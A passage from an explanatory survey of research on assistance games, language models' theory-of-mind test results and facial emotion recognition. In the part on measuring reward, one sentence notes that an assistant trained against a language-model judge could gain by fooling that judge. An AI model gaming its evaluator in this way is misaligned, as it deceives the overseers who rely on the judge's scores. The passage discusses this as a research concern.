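| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
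| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

An error of 12.23 means the PPO model typically gave a person's actual move a probability of about 1 in 200,000, compared with about 1 in 7 for piKL. In this game, the builder model based on Boltzmann rationality was much faster than any of the people, but it was almost useless for predicting their moves.

The imitation model predicted single moves best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors added up over a session. Centaur had a similar weakness when simulating a whole session. The piKL model was slightly less accurate than the imitation model on single moves but built at nearly human speed.

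Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL models did best, and those trained with the reward-maximising models did worst. For the main experiments, the team chose the piKL model that had learned from all 18 sessions.

### Results in simulation and with people

The main comparison was with two assistants that learned by imitation. The first learned from 10,000 simulated sessions, with the blueprint removed, to predict a builder's next action. It acted when it was confident, and resembles a program that autocompletes code. The second received further training to copy the experienced human helper. The table shows the results with the chosen human model on houses that none of the assistants had seen.

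| Assistant | Actions taken by the simulated human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies the human helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero reduced the simulated human's work by 27%, and the pair completed slightly more of the house than the human model did alone.

Sixteen people then built the same house five times each. The first build was for practice. They did the other four in varying order: alone, with the assistant that copied the helper, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. Nobody told them which assistant they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the copying assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone.

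Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. After they broke one or two wrong blocks, it would often break the others, as in the wall example.

The study shows that a trained assistant can infer a detailed goal that a person never states and act on it usefully. It is weaker evidence that assistance games beat other ways of training assistants. The copying assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions of human help, while AssistanceZero practised for about 8 million steps of simulated play. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test full reinforcement learning from human feedback. They argue that it would be hard to apply because more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and raters can't easily judge whether a step left was better than a step up.

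### When a question is worth asking

The Minecraft assistant cannot ask whether the roof should be flat. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extends assistance games to language models that can ask such questions. Its method, REVOIR, works without additional training of the model.

First, a language model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. These scores become REVOIR's belief, a probability for each possible intent. REVOIR then uses the model to simulate how users with each intent would answer a question, and estimates how much better it could act after hearing the answer. This expected improvement is the value of information. REVOIR compares two totals:

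V_ask = expected reward of acting after the answer − cost of the question and answer

V_act = expected reward of acting now − cost of the action

If the user can correct a mistake, V_act also includes the expected benefit of the correction, minus a penalty for making it. REVOIR asks a question only if V_ask is higher than V_act.

Suppose a man asks a household robot for coffee with milk. The robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to his wanting cow's milk and 0.3 to his wanting oat milk. The right coffee scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and asking him a question subtracts 0.1 for the time and annoyance.

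- If the robot uses cow's milk without asking, the expected reward is 0.7.
- If it asks, it will make the right coffee, for a total of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

The robot should ask. If it were already 95% sure about cow's milk, acting would be worth 0.95 and asking would waste his time.

Now suppose he can send back the wrong coffee, which reduces the value by 0.2. Acting is then worth 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.94, so the robot should make the coffee with cow's milk and let him correct it. If cow's milk would make him ill, the mistake would be far worse and the robot should ask first.

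Many other methods choose the question that reduces uncertainty most, which can lead to pointless questions. If the robot has no idea whether he prefers the blue mug or the white one, asking about the mug resolves more uncertainty than asking about the milk (1 bit against 0.88). But if he barely cares which mug he gets, the answer hardly helps the robot.

### Fewer questions about breakfast

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a benchmark in which an agent prepares breakfast in a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects. Each simulated user has preferences they don't mention in the request, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The score is the percentage of these preferences that the finished meal satisfies. All the methods in the table used the same language model and were tested on new users.

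| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct, which reasons in words before acting | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO, fine-tuned to ask useful questions | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users' preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Told all the preferences in advance | 65.5% | 0 |

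Without examples, REVOIR did about as well as the agent that always asked, but it asked only a tenth as many questions. Even the agent that knew every preference left a third of them unsatisfied, so discovering what people want solves only part of the problem.

The improvement depends on how REVOIR represents preferences as well as on its rule for when to ask. The version in the table keeps a separate probability for each preference. Versions that weighed complete lists of preferences scored only 33 to 36% without examples, no better than ReAct. The comparison with other methods is also imperfect, because their scores come from an earlier study in which agents could ask questions while cooking. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before cooking, which should have put it at a disadvantage.

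A second test used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. In one setting with a small model, REVOIR asked an average of 2.4 questions when users could correct wrong answers, compared with 5.2 when they couldn't. Users made an average of 1.2 corrections. Counting these, the total number of clarifications fell, and the answers were slightly better. With this model, every other method needed more clarifications in total when users could correct it.

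Ordinary reasoning models did not handle this trade-off well. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort, and it asked fewer questions as the effort increased. Above the "low" setting it asked very few, and its answers did not improve consistently. The researchers suggest that the model used its extra reasoning to try to improve its answer instead of considering whether it had understood the question.

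But asking isn't always better than answering directly. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite beat all the interactive methods in this test by listing the actors from several versions of the film. The scoring favoured this approach because it didn't penalise long answers. For a factual question, covering every likely meaning may also be quicker for the user than replying to a question. A household robot asked for breakfast would have to make several to cover the likely meanings.

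### When the simulated user is wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues get around it by assuming that the builder is trying to build the blueprint, a safe assumption in their experiment because they told the builder to build it.

REVOIR's evidence comes almost entirely from simulated users. To check them, nine people read logged conversations from the factual-question test and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Their judgements matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 conversations, but they rejected only 8 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. The test may therefore exaggerate the benefit of asking clarifying questions, because its simulated user is too hard to please.

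Some real users also don't answer properly. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the simulated user reply to a fifth of the questions with remarks such as "I don't remember exactly", REVOIR still gave the best or nearly the best answers. This is encouraging because REVOIR's model of the user didn't include such replies. The team still lists tests with real people as a next step.

An assistant can also misjudge whether a person is trying to tell it something. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot who each add one block to a stack of two. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human wants the wide shape, the robot initially gives it a probability of 0.2, and the human puts a block at the side.

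A "literal" robot assumes that people act as if they were working alone. It expects someone who wants the wide shape to always make this move, and someone who wants the tall shape to make it half the time, since either order works. The probability of the wide shape rises only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. Whenever the initial probability of the wide shape is below a third, nothing the human does, including starting with a block on top, can make this robot build it.

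A "pragmatic" robot assumes that people choose moves that make their goal clear to it. Someone who wanted the tall shape could just as easily have put the block on top, which would have left no doubt. So when a person puts the block at the side, the robot infers that they want the wide shape and completes it.

The pragmatic robot does badly if people don't know this code. Suppose 80% of people want the tall shape and half of those start at the side without thinking about it. The pragmatic robot then builds the wrong shape for 40% of people, while the literal robot fails only the 20% who want the wide one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the pragmatic robot gives people more control even if its assumptions about them are inaccurate, because its response depends more on what they do. This is a good argument for a robot that works every day with the same person, who can learn how it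 responds, but it is less convincing for a robot that meets strangers. The evidence comes from calculations, without human participants.

### Goals the assistant never considered

Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, so if an assistant's prior leaves out the true goal, more evidence will only make it more confident in a wrong one. If someone wanted a ruin with half a roof, for example, the assistant might keep building the other half, and the person would have to keep breaking it. The Minecraft test doesn't show how serious this problem is, because the training and test houses came from the same collection.

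One way to handle a goal missing from the assistant's list is to let the list grow. REVOIR's language model proposes possible intents again after each message, so a surprising answer can lead it to add a new one. This helps only if the model can generate the right intent. Another way is for the assistant to do less when no goal on its list explains the person's behaviour well. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say a robot would typically do this.

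A related problem is measuring the reward during training. An assistance game gives the assistant no reason to deceive people as long as the reward measures their true goal. In Minecraft, the training program can measure this by comparing the house with the blueprint. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest writing descriptions of many tasks, then using one language model to play the user and another to judge whether the conversation achieved the task. The assistant could still gain by fooling the judge, though not by fooling the simulated user. Developers would also have to decide what counts as good advice for the woman who wants to sell candles, since there is no blueprint for her goal.

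### Which games a computer can solve

Planning under uncertainty about a goal is generally intractable, and even approximations take a lot of computation. On the ambiguous questions, REVOIR used between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens (pieces of text) with a small model, compared with 2,600 for ReAct. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that becomes useful only after a second one.

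Two results from 2026 identify cases that can be solved efficiently. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of pragmatic reasoning is enough when every goal has its own signal and the human loses nothing by giving it, as in the blocks example. The computing time is then proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a human and an assistant who play many rounds and learn from the rewards. The human's preference can change between rounds. Their algorithms run in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The researchers also prove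 that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, an equality that most computer scientists believe is false. The guarantee requires both the assistant and the human to follow prescribed learning algorithms, which few people would do in everyday tasks.

Neither result covers the Minecraft game, because the computing time in both depends on the number of goals, and a program can't go through 10^400 of them. AssistanceZero instead predicts each location separately, so with 1,100 locations and ten block types, it needs only 11,000 probabilities. REVOIR similarly gives each breakfast preference its own probability.

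The shortcut can lose information about how the parts of a goal depend on each other. If a house will be either all brick or all stone, a probability of 0.5 for each material at every location doesn't show that the blocks must match. AssistanceZero can recover much of this information because its network updates its prediction for the whole house after each human action. The first brick can change the network's predictions for the rest of the house.

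## Theory-of-mind tests given to language models

The builder in the Minecraft experiment had the blueprint and could see the blocks, so the assistant had little need to work out whether the builder was mistaken. People who work together are often mistaken, as the host was about the butter. Psychologists use short stories to test whether someone can keep track of another person's mistaken belief, and researchers now give language models the same kind of story.

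### A false-belief test

In a typical story, Maya and Tom are in the kitchen. Maya puts a lemon in the drawer and goes out. While she is away, Tom moves the lemon to the cupboard. Where will Maya look for the lemon when she comes back?

Maya will look in the drawer. The reader knows that the lemon is in the cupboard, so a correct answer is meant to prove that the reader can set this knowledge aside and reason from what Maya believes. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, children develop this ability between the ages of four and six.

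Wrong answers can have simpler causes, such as a habit of naming the last place in the story. To check for this, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) also used versions in which Tom moves something else to the cupboard and the lemon stays put. The answer is still the drawer, so a model that always names the last place gets both versions wrong. Always naming the first place would still give the right answer in both, so other researchers include a version in which Maya watches Tom move the lemon and the answer is the cupboard.

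Even with good controls, a correct answer is weaker evidence of theory of mind in a language model than in a child. A child has to suppress their own view of where the lemon is, but Strachan and colleagues point out that a model may have no view of its own to suppress, which would make the task easier. Its training data may also include many stories with the same plot.

### Five tests and 1,907 people

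Strachan and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in April 2023, and Meta's LLaMA2-70B that autumn. Each model took each of the five tests 15 times, in separate chats. About 50 people took each test, and the rest of the 1,907 participants took part in follow-up experiments. The table compares each model's scores with people's.

| Test | Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
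| False belief | Say where someone will look for an object | Same | Same | Same |
| Irony | Tell ironic remarks from sincere ones | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Hinting | Work out what an indirect remark requests | Higher | Same | Lower |
| Strange stories | Explain a bluff, a white lie or the like | Higher | Same | Lower |
| Faux pas | Recognise an accidental insult | Lower | Lower | Higher |

Four of the tests were already public, so the models could have memorised the answers. To check, Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories with the same logic. Only GPT-3.5 did worse on the new stories, and only on the faux pas test, so memorised answers can't explain most of these scores. A model could still have learned the general pattern of each test.

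### Did Lisa know the curtains were new?

Oddly, the weakest model did best on the faux pas test. In one story, Jill buys curtains for her new house and puts them up. Her friend Lisa visits, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, since a friend would be unlikely to insult them on purpose.

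Both GPT models recognised that Jill would be hurt. But when they got the key question wrong, they nearly always answered that the story didn't give enough information. They said that the speaker knew in only two of 349 responses. Their usual answer is defensible on a strict reading, because the story never states what Lisa knew.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might have failed to infer what Lisa knew, identified the right answer as possible without ranking it above the alternatives, or ranked it highest without committing to it. The researchers then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 gave the expected answer every time, which supports the third explanation.

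However, a model that always assumes ignorance would also get a perfect score. The researchers therefore wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, that the speaker did know, or neither. GPT-4's answers shifted in both directions, as people's did. For the neutral version, GPT-4 answered that it couldn't tell in 42 of 90 responses, compared with 28 of 303 for people.

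LLaMA2-70B answered the neutral stories and the ones that implied knowledge in much the same way. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, including the harmless ones. Its high score on the original test probably came from a bias towards assuming ignorance, so the test had ranked the two models in the wrong order.

Strachan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's caution came from training meant to stop the model from making unsupported claims. They didn't test this, and outsiders can't easily do so because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of GPT-4's training.

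### Kosinski's claim and Ullman's changes

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning language. Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, summarise his 2024 study, which gave 11 models 40 false-belief tasks. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the tasks from scratch. Each task consisted of eight stories: one with a false belief, three similar ones in which the character's belief was true, and a reversed version of each. To pass a task, a model had to get all eight stories right, and someone guessing between two places would have at most a 1 in 256 chance of doing so.

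The oldest models solved none of the tasks, and two from late 2022 and early 2023 each solved about 20%. GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds solved in earlier research. Kosinski accepted that the models might be using strategies unlike human theory of mind.

Tomer Ullman had meanwhile shown that small changes to such stories could make models fail. He tested a GPT-3-generation model with changes such as making the containers transparent or asking about the person who had moved the object. An equivalent change to Maya's story would be for Tom to put the lemon in a glass jar on the counter. Maya would see it as soon as she came back, but a model that had learned only the usual plot would still predict that she would look in the drawer.

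*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a dilemma in which either the tests are valid and the models that pass them have theory of mind, or the models lack it and the tests need rethinking. But a test may be valid for children and not for models, because a model may have learned the plot from thousands of similar texts, which is unlikely for a child.

Ullman's changes are also harder than they look. Strachan and colleagues gave similar stories to GPT models and 757 people. The models did poorly, but people also failed on half of the changes. Some of the models' errors may have little to do with reasoning about minds. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes research that traced many of them to gaps in the models' knowledge of the physical world. A model with no experience of transparent bags may fail to infer that anyone looking at one can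 see what is inside. Babarczy and colleagues report that spelling out the missing inference in the prompt prevented some of these failures.

Gaps in physical knowledge don't seem to explain all of the models' failures on these tests. Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, used a program to generate stories, then asked models what had happened and what the characters believed. Most of the models were more accurate about what had happened.

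### Who was in the room

Following a real conversation requires keeping track of more than following a simple story does. FANToM, a test that Kim and colleagues published in 2023, uses written conversations in which people come and go. For example, Ana might leave and miss Ben telling the others his dog's name. The model answers several questions about this gap in Ana's knowledge, such as what she thinks the dog is called, who knows its name, and whether she has heard a particular fact.

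The strictest score counts a set of questions as passed only if the model gets all of them right. A model that got each of five questions right 90% of the time, independently, would pass only 59% of the sets. In 2023, people passed 87.5% of the sets and GPT-4, the best model, passed 12.3%.

A rerun in 2026 used 174 of the 870 sets. GPT-5.5 passed 67.4% of them, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each passed more than 60%. Another language model marked the answers this time, which may explain some of the improvement, but a rise of this size is unlikely to come from grading alone. The human score still dates from the original study.

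The newer models were better at choosing between two statements about someone's belief than at listing everyone who knew a fact. People did about equally well on both. Claude Opus 4.8 mistakenly answered as if a man knew a story the others had told before he arrived. GPT-5.5 left a person off the list because he had never explicitly confirmed what he had heard, an error that resembles GPT-4's caution about the curtains.

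Some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible. In one conversation, Elena hears about a family tradition and leaves. Nina arrives later, and Collin greets her as "Elena". According to the answer key, Collin believes Nina hasn't heard about the tradition. But if he has mistaken her for Elena, he probably believes she has.

### What models can learn from text alone

People often write about what others know and think, so a system trained to predict text might learn something about beliefs. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) examined how much, testing 41 models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. All are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and inspect them.

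The researchers used 12 stories with 16 versions each. In half of the versions, the character was away when someone moved the object, and in the other half the character saw the move. Each passage stopped just before the location, as in "John thinks the book is in the". The researchers then compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two places:

log odds = ln P(old place) − ln P(new place)

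The log odds should be positive if John missed the move and negative if he saw it. A model can be sensitive to what John knows and still answer wrongly. For example, it might give the old place a probability of 0.6 and the new one 0.3 when John was away, and 0.5 and 0.4 when he was present. The log odds fall from 0.69 to 0.22, which is the right direction, but the model still gives the old place the higher probability when John has watched the book move.

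Fourteen of the 41 models were reliably sensitive to what the character knew. The best models chose the right place 74.5% of the time, and the average was 56.4%, not much better than guessing. The 613 human participants, who each completed one passage, were right 82.7% of the time. Larger models generally did better, and a tenfold increase in size added about 8 percentage points.

Trott and colleagues also found that both people and models were more likely to choose the old place after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". This may be because writers often use "thinks" when somebody is wrong. The verb's effect was about as large in people as in the typical model, so people could in principle have picked it up from language alone. The effect of what John had seen was larger in people than in any of the models, so language statistics, at least as these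 models had learned them, were not enough to account for it.

The study did not include the strongest commercial models, which might close the gap. The question format also matters. LLaMA2-70B was nearly perfect on Strachan and colleagues' false-belief stories, where it answered a direct question instead of completing a sentence, and people also did better on those stories.

### Two verdicts on GPT-4o

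GPT-4o has done as well as people in one recent study and failed basic requirements for theory of mind in another.

Babarczy and colleagues compared five models with 30 university students on a set of strange stories. In one, the Red army captures a Blue soldier and asks where his army's tanks are. His captors expect him to lie, but he tells them the truth, that the tanks are in the mountains. An answer scores two points if it recognises the double bluff (he expects them not to believe him and to search by the sea), one if it says only that he wants to mislead them, and none if it gives a reason such as "he was scared".

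The researchers removed many of the clues, including explicit mentions of what the characters thought. In another version, they added irrelevant facts, such as the prisoner having a concussion. GPT-4o scored about as well as the students overall. Neither change lowered its score significantly, but the irrelevant facts lowered the students' scores. GPT-3.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Phi 3 all did worse than the students, and their scores fell when clues were missing.

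GPT-4o and the students both had the most trouble with stories about invented animals, which required no reasoning about human minds. Stories about people were therefore not especially hard for GPT-4o. But the study had only about ten students in each condition, and only one person graded the answers.

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, argue that scores on such tests can't show whether a model has a theory of mind. A theory of mind is a theory about how beliefs and desires cause actions. Someone who has one should be able to apply it to unfamiliar situations, predict actions from mental states and infer mental states from actions. In November 2024, they tested whether the 13 May 2024 version of GPT-4o could do this.

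In the first setting, a character named Jason stands next to a box, with a basket about 50 steps away. He has beliefs about which fruit each contains, and he may like apples, oranges or both. He should walk to the basket only if he believes the box holds only a fruit he dislikes. GPT-4o's predictions across all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents matched this rule better than simpler ones, such as "always choose the nearer container".

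The second setting had the same structure but replaced the containers with films. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and each may be an action film, a romance or both. If GPT-4o used the same model of minds in both settings, its answers in one should closely predict its answers in the other. The table shows the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What GPT-4o had to infer | Correlation between settings |
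|---|---|
| Action | 0.48 |
| Belief | 0.78 |
| Desire | 0.18 |
| Belief and desire together | 0.39 |

Only its inferences about beliefs carried over well. The settings may not be perfectly equivalent, though, because a person might walk 50 steps for an apple but sit through a dull romance to avoid waiting another 85 minutes.

That objection doesn't apply to the last test, which compared GPT-4o's answers within each setting. For example, Jason might believe the box holds apples and the basket holds oranges, and then walk to the basket. If the model infers from this that he likes only apples, it should not also predict that someone with those beliefs and tastes would open the box. Muchovej and colleagues checked whether, by GPT-4o's own predictions, the mental states it inferred would lead to the observed action. They also used inverse planning to work out what it should have inferred. On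 both measures, GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect consistency they expected.

This is good evidence that GPT-4o did not rely on a single, general model of minds in these tasks. It's less clear that people would do much better, because the researchers deliberately avoided using human answers as their standard. Babarczy and colleagues' findings are compatible with this result. They changed how much information a story contained but didn't test whether GPT-4o's explanations agreed with its predictions.

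### Mary and the mouldy crisps

A guest who knows that the host is wrong about the butter still has to work out that the host will go to the fridge. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this step with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Models then answer three questions:

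- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

Mary can't see through the can, so she doesn't know about the mould. She will therefore pay, and her behaviour is reasonable. Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and the researchers kept only those that three people all judged valid. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models tested. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

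| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |

A score of 15.3% is much worse than guessing, so GPT-4o made a consistent mistake. It judged Mary as if she knew about the mould, although it could say she didn't when asked directly.

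Gu and colleagues reminded three of the models of their own answers to the awareness question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o also improved, but it still judged behaviour correctly only 42.2% of the time. The models could often use the relevant belief when reminded of it, but they didn't use it without a reminder.

Telling the models to think step by step helped less. In one story, a woman's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o's lengthy reasoning concluded that the neighbour would keep away because the snake was dangerous, without taking into account that the neighbour couldn't see it.

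### Acting on what a partner knows

In an interactive test, a model has to use a partner's beliefs to choose its own actions, rather than only answer questions about what Mary will do. This is closer to the "functional" theory of mind that Riemer and colleagues described.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in control of agents in a simulated house. The agents have different private information, may be unable to enter some rooms, and can send only a few messages. If one agent puts a bowl on a table and another has to confirm that it is there, the first may need to tell the second. In the paper's notation, K_B(φ) means that agent B knows fact φ, which is true only if B has seen it or received a message about it. K_A(K_B(φ)) means that A knows that B knows φ. The tasks go up to three levels of knowledge, because deeper chains are hard even for people.

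The agents succeed if they put the house into the required state. At the end, the researchers also ask each agent what another agent knows. The agents could complete every task when they shared all the private information, so failures should come from poor coordination, not from an inability to move objects.

None of the seven models succeeded on any of the hardest tasks in all three attempts, but they answered an average of 45.0% of the questions about beliefs correctly. Comparing these figures exaggerates the difference in performance, because the first counts only tasks on which a model succeeded every time, while the second is an average over single attempts. The table uses the average for both.

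| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard questions answered | Hard tasks completed | Hard questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

On the hard tasks, all four models were much better at answering than at acting. On the standard tasks, GPT-5.4 did equally well at both, and the two Gemini models were better at acting. Juneja and colleagues generated the hard tasks mainly from examples that current models failed to complete, so the low completion rates partly result from the design. The test shows that a model can be better at either answering or acting, but it does not measure how often models fail to use what they know in ordinary work.

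In 93% of the failures the researchers examined, the agents had coordinated badly, for instance by withholding information a partner needed, sending messages to the wrong agent, or forgetting that a partner couldn't enter a room.

*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) found a similar problem in 16 models that process both images and text. Telling the models to reason about a partner's beliefs at a particular depth did not reliably change their behaviour. Most models failed to give coherent nonverbal signals, and when a signal was clear, the partner often failed to act on it.

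### Three readings of the results

The best language models may have learned a general model of minds. This would explain why GPT-4's answers about the faux pas stories changed with the evidence, and why GPT-4o could explain a double bluff with most of the clues removed. But a general model of minds should also give compatible answers when a question changes from "Does Mary know?" to "What will Mary do?" People make mistakes on these tests too, so perfect consistency is too high a standard, but GPT-5's drop from 98.5% to 40.0% on the same stories is much harder to reconcile with a general model of minds.

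Another reading is that models rely on learned language statistics. In one sense this is trivially true, since they learn mainly from text, and a system could also learn a model of minds from text. A more interesting claim is that models respond to superficial cues. That fits LLaMA2-70B's tendency to assume ignorance and the smaller models' trouble with missing clues, but it fits GPT-4's success on new stories less well.

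The evidence best supports a third reading, that the ability is real but depends on the task. This reading accounts for why results differ between question formats in FANToM and why GPT-4o can transfer inferences about beliefs but not desires. However, almost any mixture of successes and failures would fit it, so it is useful only if it predicts where a model will fail. *SimpleToM* suggests one such prediction, that models will often fail to use a belief they can infer unless something in the prompt draws attention to it.

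Researchers can test this by giving a model the relevant beliefs and seeing whether its actions improve. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) includes tests of this kind and separately measures what a model infers, what it decides and what happens when it acts. It reports cases where a model infers beliefs well but does not plan optimally. In such cases, better answers to false-belief questions would not be enough to make the model a better partner.

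These results don't settle whether any of the models has a theory of mind in the psychological sense. Strachan told IEEE Spectrum that nobody yet knows how to test for that. Trott and colleagues suggest checking whether a model uses the same internal components for many kinds of stories about belief. If it does, that would be better evidence of a general ability than another high test score, although an assistant would still have to use that ability at the right moment.

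## Recognising emotions in faces, stories and conversations

Researchers can check a model's answer about a false-belief story because the writer decided what the character believes. They can't check an answer about a real person's feelings this way, so developers of software that recognises emotions often train and test it on something easier to collect, such as the word an onlooker picks for a face.

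### What a face classifier learns

A developer starts with thousands of photographs of faces, each labelled with an emotion such as "anger" or "happiness". A network takes the pixels as input and assigns each label a probability, and training raises the probability of the label each photograph was given. Centaur's training did much the same with participants' choices. A voice classifier learns in the same way from recordings, using pitch, loudness and pace instead of facial features such as brows and lips.

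The emotion label on a photograph of a face may be the emotion an actor was asked to pose, an onlooker's judgement, or the pictured person's own report. Suppose a woman squints at a departures board because she has left her glasses at home, and three onlookers label her photograph "anger". A classifier that answers "anger" will be counted as correct, and adding more photographs labelled by onlookers won't fix this error.

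*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a long review of the evidence, found that bodily measurements don't provide a better standard for identifying emotions. When people are angry, their skin conductance, a measure of sweating, may rise, fall or stay the same, and it also rises during other emotions. Patterns of brain activity that distinguish anger from sadness in one study don't reappear in the next. Scientists most often rely on self-reports, but people are sometimes unaware of an emotion or unable to put it into words. When researchers report accuracy, they are therefore reporting how well people's judgements agree, whether those people are participants, scientists or onlookers.

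Software is better at describing a facial expression than at identifying its cause. The Facial Action Coding System divides expressions into small movements, such as lowering the brow or pulling up the corners of the lips. Barrett and colleagues report that programs agree with expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed faces seen from the front. In a 2017 competition, 38 programs trained on a million images scored below 83% on pictures from everyday life. Newer programs may do better, but even a perfect record of the woman's brow movements would not show that she had forgotten her glasses.

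### How often angry people scowl

Many products have relied on the assumption that each emotion has its own facial expression. Barrett and colleagues quote Microsoft's description of a service that detected anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Microsoft said these emotions were "cross-culturally and universally communicated" through particular expressions.

The best test of this assumption is a meta-analysis of 76 studies and 4,487 people. On average, people made the expected face in only 22% of the episodes in which they were supposed to be feeling the emotion, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between how strongly people made the face and how strongly they seemed to feel the emotion averaged 0.31. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett says that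 angry people scowl about 25% of the time and may also cry, smile or gasp.

These percentages measure reliability, the probability of a scowl given anger. A classifier needs the reverse, the probability of anger given a scowl, which also depends on how often people scowl when they aren't angry. Suppose a call centre has 1,000 video clips of its staff, and the employee is angry in 100 of them. If people scowl in 25% of the angry clips and 5% of the others, there will be 25 angry scowls and 45 scowls with some other cause. If a program reports anger whenever it sees a scowl, 36% of its reports will be correct, and it will miss 75 of the 100 angry clips. If people scowl in only 1% of the other clips, 74% of its reports will be correct. Most published studies don't report how often people scowl when they aren't angry, so it's unclear which case is more realistic.

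Field studies have produced similarly low figures, so the weak emotions that laboratories may provoke are probably only part of the explanation. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in the first and 25 of 119 in the second gave a "Duchenne" smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes and is supposed to show real happiness. All eight smiles in the first study came while the winner was interacting with somebody. Whether a winner was facing an audience predicted the smile better than how happy he said he was.

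Even professional actors vary in the facial expressions they use to portray the same emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. People who rated the photographs also changed their judgements when they could read the scenario.

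### Faces in other cultures, and a European ban

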